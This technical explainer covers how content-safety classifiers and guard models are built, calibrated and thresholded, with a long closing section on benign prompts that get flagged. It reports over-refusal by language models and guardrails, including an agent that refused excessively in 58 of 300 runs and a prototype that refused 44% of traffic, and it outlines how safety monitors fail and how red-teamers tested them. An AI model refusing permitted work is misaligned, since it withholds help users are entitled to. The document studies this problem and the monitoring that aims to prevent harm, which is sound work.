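For a rare category the limit may be much lower, because borderline texts can outnumber clear ones.

The same thing happens in training. Classifiers commonly minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for a post that a share p of annotators call harmful is, on average,

−p · log(q) − (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

where q is the model's score. The loss is smallest when q equals p, so the ideal score for the disputed post is 0.6. More labels of the same kind, or a larger model, won't move it towards 0 or 1. A clearer definition might, because it changes how people label the post.

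Teams often take a majority vote instead, which turns the 60–40 split into a single "harmful" label. Markov and colleagues warn that this can erase the views of minorities, including in decisions about speech that concerns them. Keeping each annotator's label preserves the disagreement but makes the training set more complicated.

Qwen built Qwen3Guard's "controversial" class from disagreements between models rather than from human votes. It split its training data in half and trained models on each half with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. These models then labelled the other half, and Qwen marked a text as controversial when their labels conflicted. The class therefore contains texts whose label depends on the training mix, and these may not be the ones people disagree about.

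It does reveal how much benchmarks disagree with each other. Developers can count controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). For the 8-billion-parameter version, the F1 scores on three sets of prompts were:

| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |

Both columns use the same model and texts and differ only in how they treat borderline texts, which moves the score by 12 to 15 points in opposite directions. Qwen's headline average of 90.0 for English prompts uses whichever mode scored better on each benchmark. Developers have to pick a mode before knowing which one suits their traffic, so they should expect a somewhat lower score.

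### Synthetic examples

A new project may have no examples for some categories. Markov and colleagues had GPT-3, an early large language model, write texts about self-harm from a template with changeable parts, such as who the narrator was, when the event took place and how well the person wrote. Each text also had to include a random word, such as "camera", for variety. People then labelled the results. For categories that were still short of data after several rounds of active learning, the team put existing harmful examples in the prompt and asked for more like them.

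Markov and colleagues generated twice as many synthetic texts as they had labelled ones. They assumed that a synthetic text was harmful if its prompt had asked for harmful text, rather than having people label it. Adding these texts to the training data made the classifier worse, probably because the labels were too noisy.

Qwen later used automatic labels for much of a training set of more than 1.19 million samples, but had several models vote on each label. On a validation set, the voted labels reached an F1 above 0.9 against human labels. Voting removes the random mistakes of single models, but the voters were all versions of Qwen's own models, so they may share some mistakes that voting would not catch. Because language models with safety training rarely write harmful answers, Qwen used models without that training to produce them.

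### "Black women" and "black blanket"

Early versions of OpenAI's classifier labelled the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. A classifier can learn this kind of error from ordinary data. Markov and colleagues found 21 training examples that contained the phrase "all immigrants", of which 17 were harmful. A model that treated the phrase as hateful would label 81% of them correctly.

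They searched for such shortcuts by deleting words one at a time from a flagged text, as long as its score stayed above 0.8. On average, this reduced a text from 722 characters to 16. They estimated that about 97% of the remaining fragments really were unsafe. The rest included stray punctuation and fragments so long that the model had probably memorised the example.

To correct the error, they wrote sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in the subject with either a demographic group or an object such as "black blanket". The sentences about groups counted as hateful and the sentences about objects as safe. Since "black" now appeared in safe sentences and so did "selfish", neither word was enough on its own. The complete lesson needs four kinds of sentence:

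| Subject | Insulting statement | Neutral statement |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic group | hateful | safe |
| Object | safe | safe |

The published template covers only the column of insulting statements. On its own it could strengthen the error, because every sentence about a group in that column is hateful. Neutral sentences about the same groups would prevent this. The paper gives the template as an example, so the full set may well have included neutral sentences too.

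Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples to the public training data raised the average AUPRC for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. AUPRC doesn't measure how often the classifier flags harmless mentions of black women, so this large improvement is only indirect evidence that the bias shrank.

The gain also depended on the rest of the training. When Markov and colleagues used the critic described above, the same 69,000 examples slightly lowered the score for hate, from 0.491 to 0.476. Adding the 60,000 labelled production texts to the ordinary training raised the hate score to 0.843, a much larger gain than the templates produced. Templates seem most useful for fixing a specific error, or before a team has enough real data.

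Some bias remained. According to the 2022 paper, the word "gay" could still raise the hate score and "her" the sexual score. OpenAI's 2026 document still warns of bias towards demographic attributes. It repeats the improvement from 0.417 to 0.551, but attributes it to an earlier version and gives no equivalent figure for the current model.

Qwen applies the same principle to verbs. It pairs "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", so that its classifier doesn't learn to treat "make" as a sign of danger.

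### Four types of model

The same labelled data can train very different classifiers. Four types are common enough to compare:

| Type | What it reads | Computing cost | Delay | Changing the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small encoder (GLiGuard) | the text and a list of labels | low: 0.3 billion parameters | 26–73 ms | choose among trained labels, or retrain |
| Fine-tuned language model (Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard) | a prompt or exchange, with category descriptions | medium: 0.6 to 12 billion parameters | 423–486 ms for the 8-billion Qwen3Guard | edit the descriptions, with uncertain effect, or retrain |
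| Reasoning model (gpt-oss-safeguard) | the text and a written policy | high: 20 or 120 billion parameters | can be several seconds | rewrite the policy |
| Probe | the main model's internal activations | almost none beyond the main model | almost none | retrain the probe |

An encoder reads the whole text at once and returns scores for every label in a single pass. Language models generate their output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires another pass. The length of the output can therefore affect speed more than the size of the model does. In speed tests by Zaratiana and colleagues, the versions of Qwen3Guard with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters took nearly the same time, and ShieldGemma, with 27 billion, was faster than both because it generates a single word.

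GLiGuard is faster than Qwen3Guard and, on average, only slightly less accurate. Its mean F1 across five sets of prompts was 87.7, against 88.7 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and 82.5 for Llama Guard 4. It did much worse on the responses in XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions with alarming wording, scoring 74.3 against Qwen3Guard's 92.1. GLiGuard's developer ran these tests, but the weak XSTest result is consistent with the errors the developer reported over words like "charge" and "gun". A site whose users discuss medicine or crime fiction would probably be better off with Qwen3Guard, despite its slower speed.

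OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal reasoning model that preceded gpt-oss-safeguard, by rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts. OpenAI says it can now update a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. The additional size and reasoning don't seem to help much when the policy stays the same. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model had an F1 of 82.9 on OpenAI's moderation set and 79.3 on ToxicChat. Qwen3Guard's loose mode, with 8 billion parameters instead of 120 billion, scored 81.3 and 82.8. Each company ran its own tests, with different instructions, so the small differences mean little.

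Specialised guardrail training may matter less than it seems. *AdaGuard* (2026), which introduces another guardrail that reads policies, reports an overall F1 of 90.5 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard and 90.3 for Gemma 4, a general-purpose model with no guardrail training.

The delay is harder to accept. One comparison in *AdaGuard* lists delays of 7.45 and 11.55 seconds, which would be too long to hold back every reply in a chat. So OpenAI sometimes lets users see the text while Safety Reasoner is still checking it, and intervenes afterwards if necessary.

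Newer models are designed to reason without writing the reasoning out. *RealGuard* (2026) replaces the written explanation with a few internal calculation steps. Its 8-billion-parameter model took 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for GuardReasoner, which writes its reasoning in full, and had a slightly higher F1 on prompts. *LPG* (2026) does something similar for policies supplied by the user, and reports running about five times as fast as the strongest reasoning model in its comparison. If other groups confirm these results, flexible policies may no longer come with the usual long delay.

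A probe works differently from the other three because it doesn't process the text itself. While a language model reads and writes, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up:

score at token t = σ(w · a_t + b)

where a_t stands for the activations, w and b are what the probe learns, and σ is the sigmoid function. The main model has already done the expensive work. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

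Using a probe requires access to the model's activations, which most developers who use a model through an API don't have. The probe's learned weights also fit only one model, so changing the main model means training a new probe.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers combine many of these parts for a narrow purpose, stopping people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a "constitution", a written list of allowed and disallowed kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the disallowed kinds include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed kinds include explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals.

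The allowed list does the same job as the neutral sentences about demographic groups, and helps to keep the classifier from blocking chemistry homework.

A language model without safety training then writes requests for every item on both lists, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. To add variety, the developers translate and paraphrase the texts, rewrite them with known jailbreak techniques, and have a model invent new attacks. They also add ordinary harmless texts from contractors. When the policy changes, they can edit the list and generate new data. This is easier than labelling thousands of texts by hand, but they still have to retrain the classifier.

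This is close to the approach that made OpenAI's classifier worse in 2022, since the instructions given to the writing model largely determine the labels. It probably worked better for Anthropic because of the newer writing models, the filtering and the narrow subject.

The 2025 system has one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. The response classifier gives a new score at every token, and the system stops the reply as soon as a score exceeds the threshold. Since the system can't take back that decision, a single high score matters more than many low ones. The training reflects this by gradually replacing the score at each token with the highest score so far:

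p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s₁, …, s_t)

Here s_t is the score at token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Using the maximum from the beginning could make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would influence what the model learns.

The first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was much too strict for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the allowed list, recalibrated the thresholds and made the training data more varied. The refusal rate fell to about 1.74% with the same coverage of weapons. A narrower version for chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. The increase in refusals was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. This version also added 23.7% to the computing needed to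 run the main model.

The security evidence and the usability evidence come from different systems. Paid red-teamers spent thousands of hours on the strict prototype, and none found a method that reliably defeated it across all the target questions. They never attacked the later, more permissive versions, which Sharma and colleagues tested with automated attacks.

### A cheap first stage

The 2026 successor addressed a weakness in checking prompts and responses separately. A response such as "Yes, heat the second one for longer" can't be understood without the question it answers. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt as the model writes it. This made the system more robust but increased the compute it needed by about 50%.

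To save compute, Anthropic screens every exchange with a lighter classifier, which passes suspicious ones to the stronger classifier that decides whether to refuse. OpenAI uses a similar two-stage process for subjects such as biology, but its first stage detects the topic, while Anthropic's detects attempts to get around the safeguards.

The average cost of screening an exchange is

C = c₁ + e · c₂

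where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and e is the share of exchanges that the first one passes on. In Anthropic's first version, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the strong one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the strong classifier costs 1 unit, that gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, of which the first stage accounts for 77%. Making the strong classifier cheaper would therefore have saved little.

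The final version uses a probe as the first stage. The probe needs almost no compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, so total compute drops to roughly 0.055 units, about an eighth of the previous figure. For the exchanges passed on, the system combines both scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the stronger classifier. The combination works better than either part alone, apparently because a probe and a separate language model tend to make different mistakes. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it refuse anything by itself.

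Training a probe to score unfinished text takes some care. Imagine two conversations with the same harmless opening, one of which later turns harmful. If the training applies each conversation's label to every token, the probe learns to score the shared opening at 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token by

w_t = exp(z_t) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_T))

where z_t is the probe's raw score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and T is the length of the text. A harmless opening has low raw scores, so it barely counts in the harmful conversation. In a harmless conversation, a confident false alarm gets a high weight and a large penalty. The averaging also prevents one odd token from triggering a flag.

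The paper compares four systems. It gives computing costs relative to Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers:

| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small language model first | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5% | 0.050% |

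The final system ran in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier processes real traffic without affecting what users see. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, it would have refused one in 2,000 queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so it would have refused at most 0.05% of traffic by mistake.

The savings in computation are real but easy to overstate. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction relative to the compute-heavy exchange classifier, but the reduction is about 29-fold relative to the previous generation. They also compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the 0.38% was an increase in refusals, measured for a different system on a small sample. In their own table, the previous generation refused 0.073% of queries. Adding the probe to the two-stage system greatly reduced computation but led to about 14 more refusals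 per 100,000 queries.

Red-teamers found serious weaknesses in all four systems, but fewer per attempt in the later ones, and the final system did best. There were few successful attacks on any system, so the ranking of the later systems is less certain than the difference in cost.

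## Setting the threshold

Whether a classifier is a small encoder or a probe on a larger model, it produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which that score becomes a flag. The right choice depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let C_fp be the cost of a false positive and C_fn the cost of a miss, meaning a harmful prompt that gets through. If a prompt has probability p of being harmful, flagging it costs (1 − p) · C_fp on average, because the flag is a mistake only if the prompt is benign. Letting it through costs p · C_fn. Flagging is at least as cheap when

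(1 − p) · C_fp ≤ p · C_fn

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

This is a special case of the principle that Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out for classifiers in general, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. The formula is easy to misremember. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, gives a threshold of 1/5 when one mistake is five times as bad as the other, but the correct value is 1/6.

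Developers rarely know how much harm a false flag or a missed violation does, but they need only the ratio of the two to set a threshold. A threshold of 0.01 means accepting up to 99 more false flags to get one more correct flag, and a team can debate whether that is a good trade without measuring either harm.

Many guard models use a threshold of 0.5 by default, which in effect treats false positives and false negatives as equally serious. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a set of safety tests for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 reached their best F1 at a threshold of around 0.1. But F1 doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is for a particular service either, so 0.1 isn't a better default for everyone.

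### Checking calibration

The cost rule works only if p is a real probability. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the prompts it scores at 0.8 are harmful. To check this, a developer sorts labelled prompts into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of harmful prompts. A plot of one against the other is called a reliability diagram. Here is an invented example with 1,000 prompts:

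| Scores | Prompts | Average score | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 900 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |h_b − s_b|

where bin b holds n_b of the N prompts, h_b is the share of them that are harmful and s_b is their average score. In the example it comes to about 0.04, or 4%. That looks good, but only because 900 of the prompts are in the easy bottom bin. Where the classifier is most confident, it is off by 35 points. The bins near the threshold matter more than the average.

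Guard models tend to be overconfident. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them, using a version of this measure based on the model's confidence in its own verdict. Even the best had an average error of 14.4% on prompts. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, found the same overconfidence in six general-purpose models and reduced it with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by one fitted number T:

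p′ = σ( log(p / (1 − p)) / T )

The best T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, depending on the model, and the correction cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. At T = 9, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.62 and a score of 0.01 becomes 0.38. Hu's remark that scaling changes none of the verdicts is true only at a threshold of 0.5, because scaling never moves a score across 0.5. At a threshold of 0.1, a prompt with a raw score of 0.01 passes before the correction but is flagged after it.

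Scaling can't fix a classifier that gives almost every item one of two scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of the scores from one guardrail that writes out its reasoning were practically 0 or 1. At a false positive rate of 1%, the guardrail kept only about a tenth of its recall.

OpenAI used to tell developers not to interpret the endpoint's scores as probabilities, according to older documentation that a user quotes in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI announced that the scores "more accurately represent the probability" of a violation. Neither the announcement nor the 2026 developer document gives a calibration error, so developers have to measure it themselves.

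Calibration also depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. About half of the items in Hu's tests were harmful. If the base rate changes from π₀ to π, and harmful and benign prompts otherwise look the same as before, then

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a test set where half the prompts are harmful, a score of 0.99 means the odds that a prompt is harmful are 99 to 1. In traffic where 0.1% of prompts are harmful, the same score means odds of about 0.1 to 1, or a 9% probability of harm.

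### A million prompts

The base rate is also why flags on ordinary traffic are so often wrong. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts and 0.1% of them are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Of the 1,000 harmful prompts, it flags 900. Of the 999,000 benign ones, it flags 9,990. Precision is therefore 900 / (900 + 9,990), or 8.3%. In general,

precision = π · R / (π · R + (1 − π) · F)

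where R is recall and F is the false positive rate.

| Base rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 8% | 1% | 72,000 | 9,200 | 89% |

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict misbehaviour, takes the 8% figure for the share of malicious prompts from published collections of real chatbot traffic. A classifier that does well on such a collection could be wrong in eleven out of twelve flags on a service whose users seldom ask for anything harmful.

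Recall is fixed at 90% throughout the table. Raising a real classifier's threshold lowers recall along with the false positive rate, so getting from 8.3% to 47% without missing more harmful prompts requires a better classifier.

Axelsson (1999) argued that software for detecting computer break-ins would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for most of its alarms to be real. *HALLMARK* (2026) measured the same problem in language models that check papers for invented citations. With 2% of citations invented, even the best independent checker had a precision of only about 16%.

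A classifier with low precision can still be useful if a miss is much worse than a false positive. If a false positive counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 99, running no classifier results in 99,000 units, since all 1,000 harmful prompts get through. The classifier with 8.3% precision reduces this total to 19,890 (100 misses and 9,990 false flags). If a miss counts as only 1, the same classifier raises the total from 1,000 to 10,090. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the total would be 1,099, slightly worse than with no classifier.

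Hu uses the same kind of calculation to compare moderators. OLMo 2, a general-purpose model that missed 54% of harmful items, did best when at most 5% of content was harmful, because it raised fewer false alarms than the other general-purpose models in the comparison. Once a miss was weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, models that missed fewer harmful items did better.

### How small error rates add up

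False positives add up across categories and across the steps of a task. If errors were independent, thirteen categories with a false positive rate of 0.1% each would flag 1 − 0.999¹³ ≈ 1.3% of benign prompts. Under the same assumption, if a classifier checks every step an agent takes and any flag stops the run, a false positive rate of 0.5% per step would interrupt 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22% of benign 50-step runs. Interrupting only 1% of them would require a rate of about 0.02% per step.

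Both totals are lower if errors cluster on the same texts or runs. For example, an agent that sorts a hospital's poisoning records might get the same false flag at every step. If the errors coincided completely, only 0.1% of benign prompts and 0.5% of benign runs would get a flag.

However, clustering concentrates the same average number of false flags on fewer users. At 0.5% per step, a 50-step run has 0.25 false flags on average if nothing stops it. If all of them fell on 5% of runs, those runs would average five each. The hospital would probably conclude that the agent doesn't work, even though the overall figures looked fine.

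*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* introduces ResponseGuard, a fast guardrail that can check an answer after each sentence. At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95% of harmful answers but also 28.5% of benign ones. *AgentGuard* (2026) added a guardrail to the coding agent Claude Code, and the guarded agent refused too much in 58 of 300 runs. It completed 42% of benign tasks, down from 49% without the guardrail, but the share of runs that met all of the paper's safety and completion criteria rose from 21.7% to 35%. The test included adversarial steps, so the rate of excessive refusals could be quite different in ordinary coding work.

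### Different categories, different actions

Missing sexual content that involves a child is far worse than missing an insult, so the two categories need different thresholds even if their scores are equally well calibrated. If they aren't, a score of 0.4 may also mean a different probability in each category. AUPRC doesn't measure calibration, but OpenAI's figures range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, which suggests that catching the same share of harmful content will produce more false positives in some categories than in others.

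Software built around the endpoint applies thresholds in different ways. The sample code in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* blocks a message if OpenAI flags it or if its violence score exceeds 0.5. Mozilla.ai's wrapper, described on its *OpenAI Moderation* page, applies a single threshold to the highest of the thirteen scores. *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails* documents an API7 product that lets developers set a threshold for each category but then enforces only the categories they list, so a developer who adds only a stricter threshold for violence turns off enforcement for the other twelve.

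The threshold also depends on what happens after the flag. Elkan's principle extends to more than two options. Suppose a forum can let a post through, publish it and send it to a reviewer, or block it, with these invented costs:

| Action | Cost if the post is benign | Cost if it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Let it through | 0 | 100 |
| Publish and review | 1 | 20 |
| Block | 10 | 0 |

Review has a lower expected loss than letting the post through when (1 − p) + 20p < 100p, which means p is above 1/81, or about 0.012. Blocking has a lower expected loss than review when 10(1 − p) < (1 − p) + 20p, which means p is above 9/29, or about 0.31. The forum should therefore review posts with p between 1.2% and 31% and block those above. Sending a flagged request to a weaker model would add another row with its own losses.

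### Choosing a threshold from your own traffic

A threshold set on one dataset can produce a much higher false positive rate on another. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on one set of images and got 16% to 17% on another. Calibrating the scores first didn't prevent this. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested thresholds from one subject area on another, across 20 areas. The median false positive rate rose only from 5% to 7%, but in the worst 5% of cases it was at least 26%.

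A developer therefore needs a labelled sample of the traffic that the classifier will screen. One way to use it is as follows:

1. Score a large batch of recent traffic. As in active learning, pick some items at random and some extra ones with high scores. Record each item's chance of selection.
2. Have people label the items by category without seeing the scores.
3. Split the items into a part for choosing thresholds and a part for testing them, with all messages from one user in the same part.
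4. Agree on the cost ratio for each category and action.
5. Try every distinct score as a threshold T and keep the one that minimises

   C(T) = C_fp · (weighted false positives) + C_fn · (weighted misses).

An item's weight is 1 divided by its chance of selection. If the team labelled one in a hundred low-scoring prompts, each harmful one it found there counts as a hundred. The team should then fix the threshold and measure its errors once on the test set. After that, it should log the flags on live traffic for a while before acting on them.

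*SecureBank* (2025) uses a similar search for bank fraud, weighting a miss 50 times as heavily as a false positive. Its best threshold produced 34 false positives and 13 misses on the data used to choose it, for a weighted total of 34 + 13 × 50 = 684. scikit-learn includes a tool that automates the search.

With too few harmful examples, the minimum can depend on one or two prompts. A simpler option is to fix an acceptable false positive rate and set the threshold from benign prompts alone. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) uses the lowest threshold that flags no more than 1% of benign prompts. With 1,000 benign prompts, that is roughly the tenth-highest score, and chance could put the true rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. A target of 0.1% needs ten times as many prompts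 for the same relative precision.

### When the provider changes the model

In 2024, OpenAI said its scores would be much more consistent across future moderation models, but its current guide still warns that recalibration may be needed. Even if a new model ranks prompts as well as the old one, the old threshold may no longer work. If every score rises by the same amount, the order stays the same, but some benign prompts that were below the threshold end up above it.

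Shire and Kim tested this by keeping a probe and its threshold fixed while replacing the language model underneath with a related version. In 10 of 18 comparisons the false positive rate at least doubled, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet the AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one, never changed by more than 0.0058. In another comparison, the false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, and recall dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. A probe depends directly on the model that changed, so it is probably more fragile than a separate text classifier. The changes may not be as large for OpenAI's endpoint, but a fixed threshold could still produce different error rates there when the underlying model changes.

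To correct the false positive rate, Shire and Kim scored stored benign prompts with the new model and reset the threshold to target 1%. In the nine comparisons where they report the result, this brought the average false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target, without any new labels. This didn't measure how much harmful content the classifier now caught, which would also require stored harmful prompts.

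Developers also have to notice when the model changes. In OpenAI's sample response, the model field contains only "omni-moderation-latest", a name that could stay the same after an upgrade. Developers could detect a change by scoring the same few hundred prompts every day, and the endpoint is free.

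## Measuring false positives on benign prompts

A developer can use stored benign prompts to reset a threshold after an upgrade, but the resulting false positive rate depends heavily on which prompts they stored. Developers and researchers use three kinds of benign prompts. Ordinary prompts are everyday requests, such as for help with a maths problem or a recipe for lentil soup. Lookalike prompts are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. Traffic samples are prompts that people sent to the service.

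A classifier's false positive rate depends on which benign prompts it is tested on. The same classifier could flag none of a set of maths problems, half of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and 0.4% of a sample of a service's benign traffic. Only the traffic sample shows how often the classifier will flag that service's users by mistake. Public prompt sets are still useful because they contain no customers' private messages, and the prompts that resemble harmful ones help to show which words or topics cause the errors.

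### Easy prompts flatter a classifier

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tested HERALD, a classifier that reads a language model's activations at every layer, on seven sets of benign prompts. They built four versions of it, each on a different language model. For some of the sets, the table gives the lowest and highest share of prompts flagged across the four versions.

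| Benign set | Contents | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | school mathematics | 0% |
| Codex | programming tasks | 0% |
| MMLU | exam questions | 0.3–0.6% |
| TruthfulQA | questions that invite common misconceptions | 2.1–2.9% |
| Alpaca | general instructions | 2.9–6.1% |
| Average of all seven sets | | 1.1–1.4% |

Mohammad and Bayazıt report false positives on fewer than 1.5% of benign prompts, which is true of the average but not of Alpaca or TruthfulQA. The version built on Mistral flagged an average of 1.4% across the benign sets but 6.1% of Alpaca, which is probably the closest set to what people ask a general chatbot. Adding three more maths sets with no flags would lower that average to 1.0% without changing the classifier.

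But maths problems aren't easy for every classifier. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in guardrails of three cloud platforms, which it leaves unnamed. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, set every filter to its strictest level and sent 1,000 benign prompts. These came from collections of photography prompts, encyclopedia questions, maths problems and Python code, with some deliberately awkward ones added, such as a question about the War on Drugs. The input filters blocked the following:

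| Type of prompt | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| Maths | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Factual questions | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Images | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All types | 1 | 6 | 131 |

Every prompt that Platforms 1 and 2 blocked at this stage was a request to review harmless code. One contained a script for plotting data in two or three dimensions. Unit 42 suggests that the filters misclassify certain keywords or formats in code as an attack. HERALD flagged none of the programming tasks in Codex, but that doesn't show how it would handle long pasted scripts.

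Unit 42 doesn't say how many prompts of each type it sent. If each type made up a quarter of the 1,000, Platform 3 blocked 10% of the code reviews and 38% of the maths questions. The team finished its tests before 10 March 2025 and used the strictest settings, so the rates on today's default settings could be much lower.

### Prompts that only look harmful

The best-known set of benign prompts that resemble harmful ones is XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), they wrote 250 safe prompts by hand to find language models that refuse harmless questions. They identified lexical overfitting as a main cause of these refusals, meaning that the model reacts to a word such as "kill" instead of to the request. A year later, Cui and colleagues published OR-Bench, which extends the idea to 80,000 prompts in ten categories,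 including a "hard" subset of about a thousand.

Results on OR-Bench vary widely. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts (2.2%) and 11 of 805 ordinary instructions (1.4%). On the hard subset, *Exstill* (2026) reports that two sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged 72.7% and 82.2%, and gpt-oss-safeguard 90.5%. The developer's own two guardrails flagged 7.2% and 14.9%. The two papers' results differ partly because they tested different classifiers, but probably in large part because they used different prompts. A false positive rate on OR-Bench therefore means little unless the developer names the subset, and a rate on the hard prompts doesn't predict how often a classifier will flag ordinary ones.

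Language models now do well on the older sets. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) pooled 5,914 benign prompts from XSTest, OR-Bench and several later collections and sent each to six models. It describes the classic sets as nearly saturated, so they no longer separate good models from better ones. But the hard subset evidently still separates classifiers, given the range from 7.2% to 90.5%.

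Newer sets are harder or more specialised. FalseReject (2025) has a test set of about 1,100 prompts, and *RefusalBench* (2026) uses 141 prompts about biological research. NotInject contains harmless prompts with words that often appear in prompt injections. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) grouped the NotInject prompts by the number of these trigger words. Granite, one of the guardrails it tested, flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the former and 3.5% of the latter. These rates imply only about 113 prompts in each group, so Granite's increase is from 2 prompts to 12.

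ShieldGemma flagged nothing in NotInject. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, it also missed almost all violations in finance and law, so it may simply flag very little. *HE-Guardrail* similarly warns that two detectors flagged almost none of its benign prompts because their rules were more permissive. A developer who tests only on benign prompts can't tell whether a classifier is accurate or rarely flags anything.

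### Flags and refusals

XSTest and OR-Bench were made to measure over-refusal by language models. Researchers now also run these prompts through classifiers, and often call the false positives "over-refusal" too. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), for example, reports its guardrail's false positive rate on XSTest as a measure of over-refusal. A classifier's false positive and a model's refusal may look the same to the user, but raising the classifier's threshold doesn't change how often the model refuses.

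*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can count guardrail blocks and model refusals separately using responses they have already stored. When a guardrail of this type blocks a prompt, it returns a fixed message and the model never receives the prompt. Every exact copy of that message therefore marks a guardrail block. A person or a second model can then look for refusals among the remaining responses.

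Suppose a guardrail blocks 30 of 1,000 benign prompts and the model refuses 20 of the other 970. Users see 50 failures, or 5%. The classifier's false positive rate is 3%, and the model's over-refusal rate on the prompts that reached it is about 2.1%. Removing the guardrail would recover up to 30 answers, but the model might refuse some of those prompts too. The developer can find out how many by running the same prompts without the guardrail.

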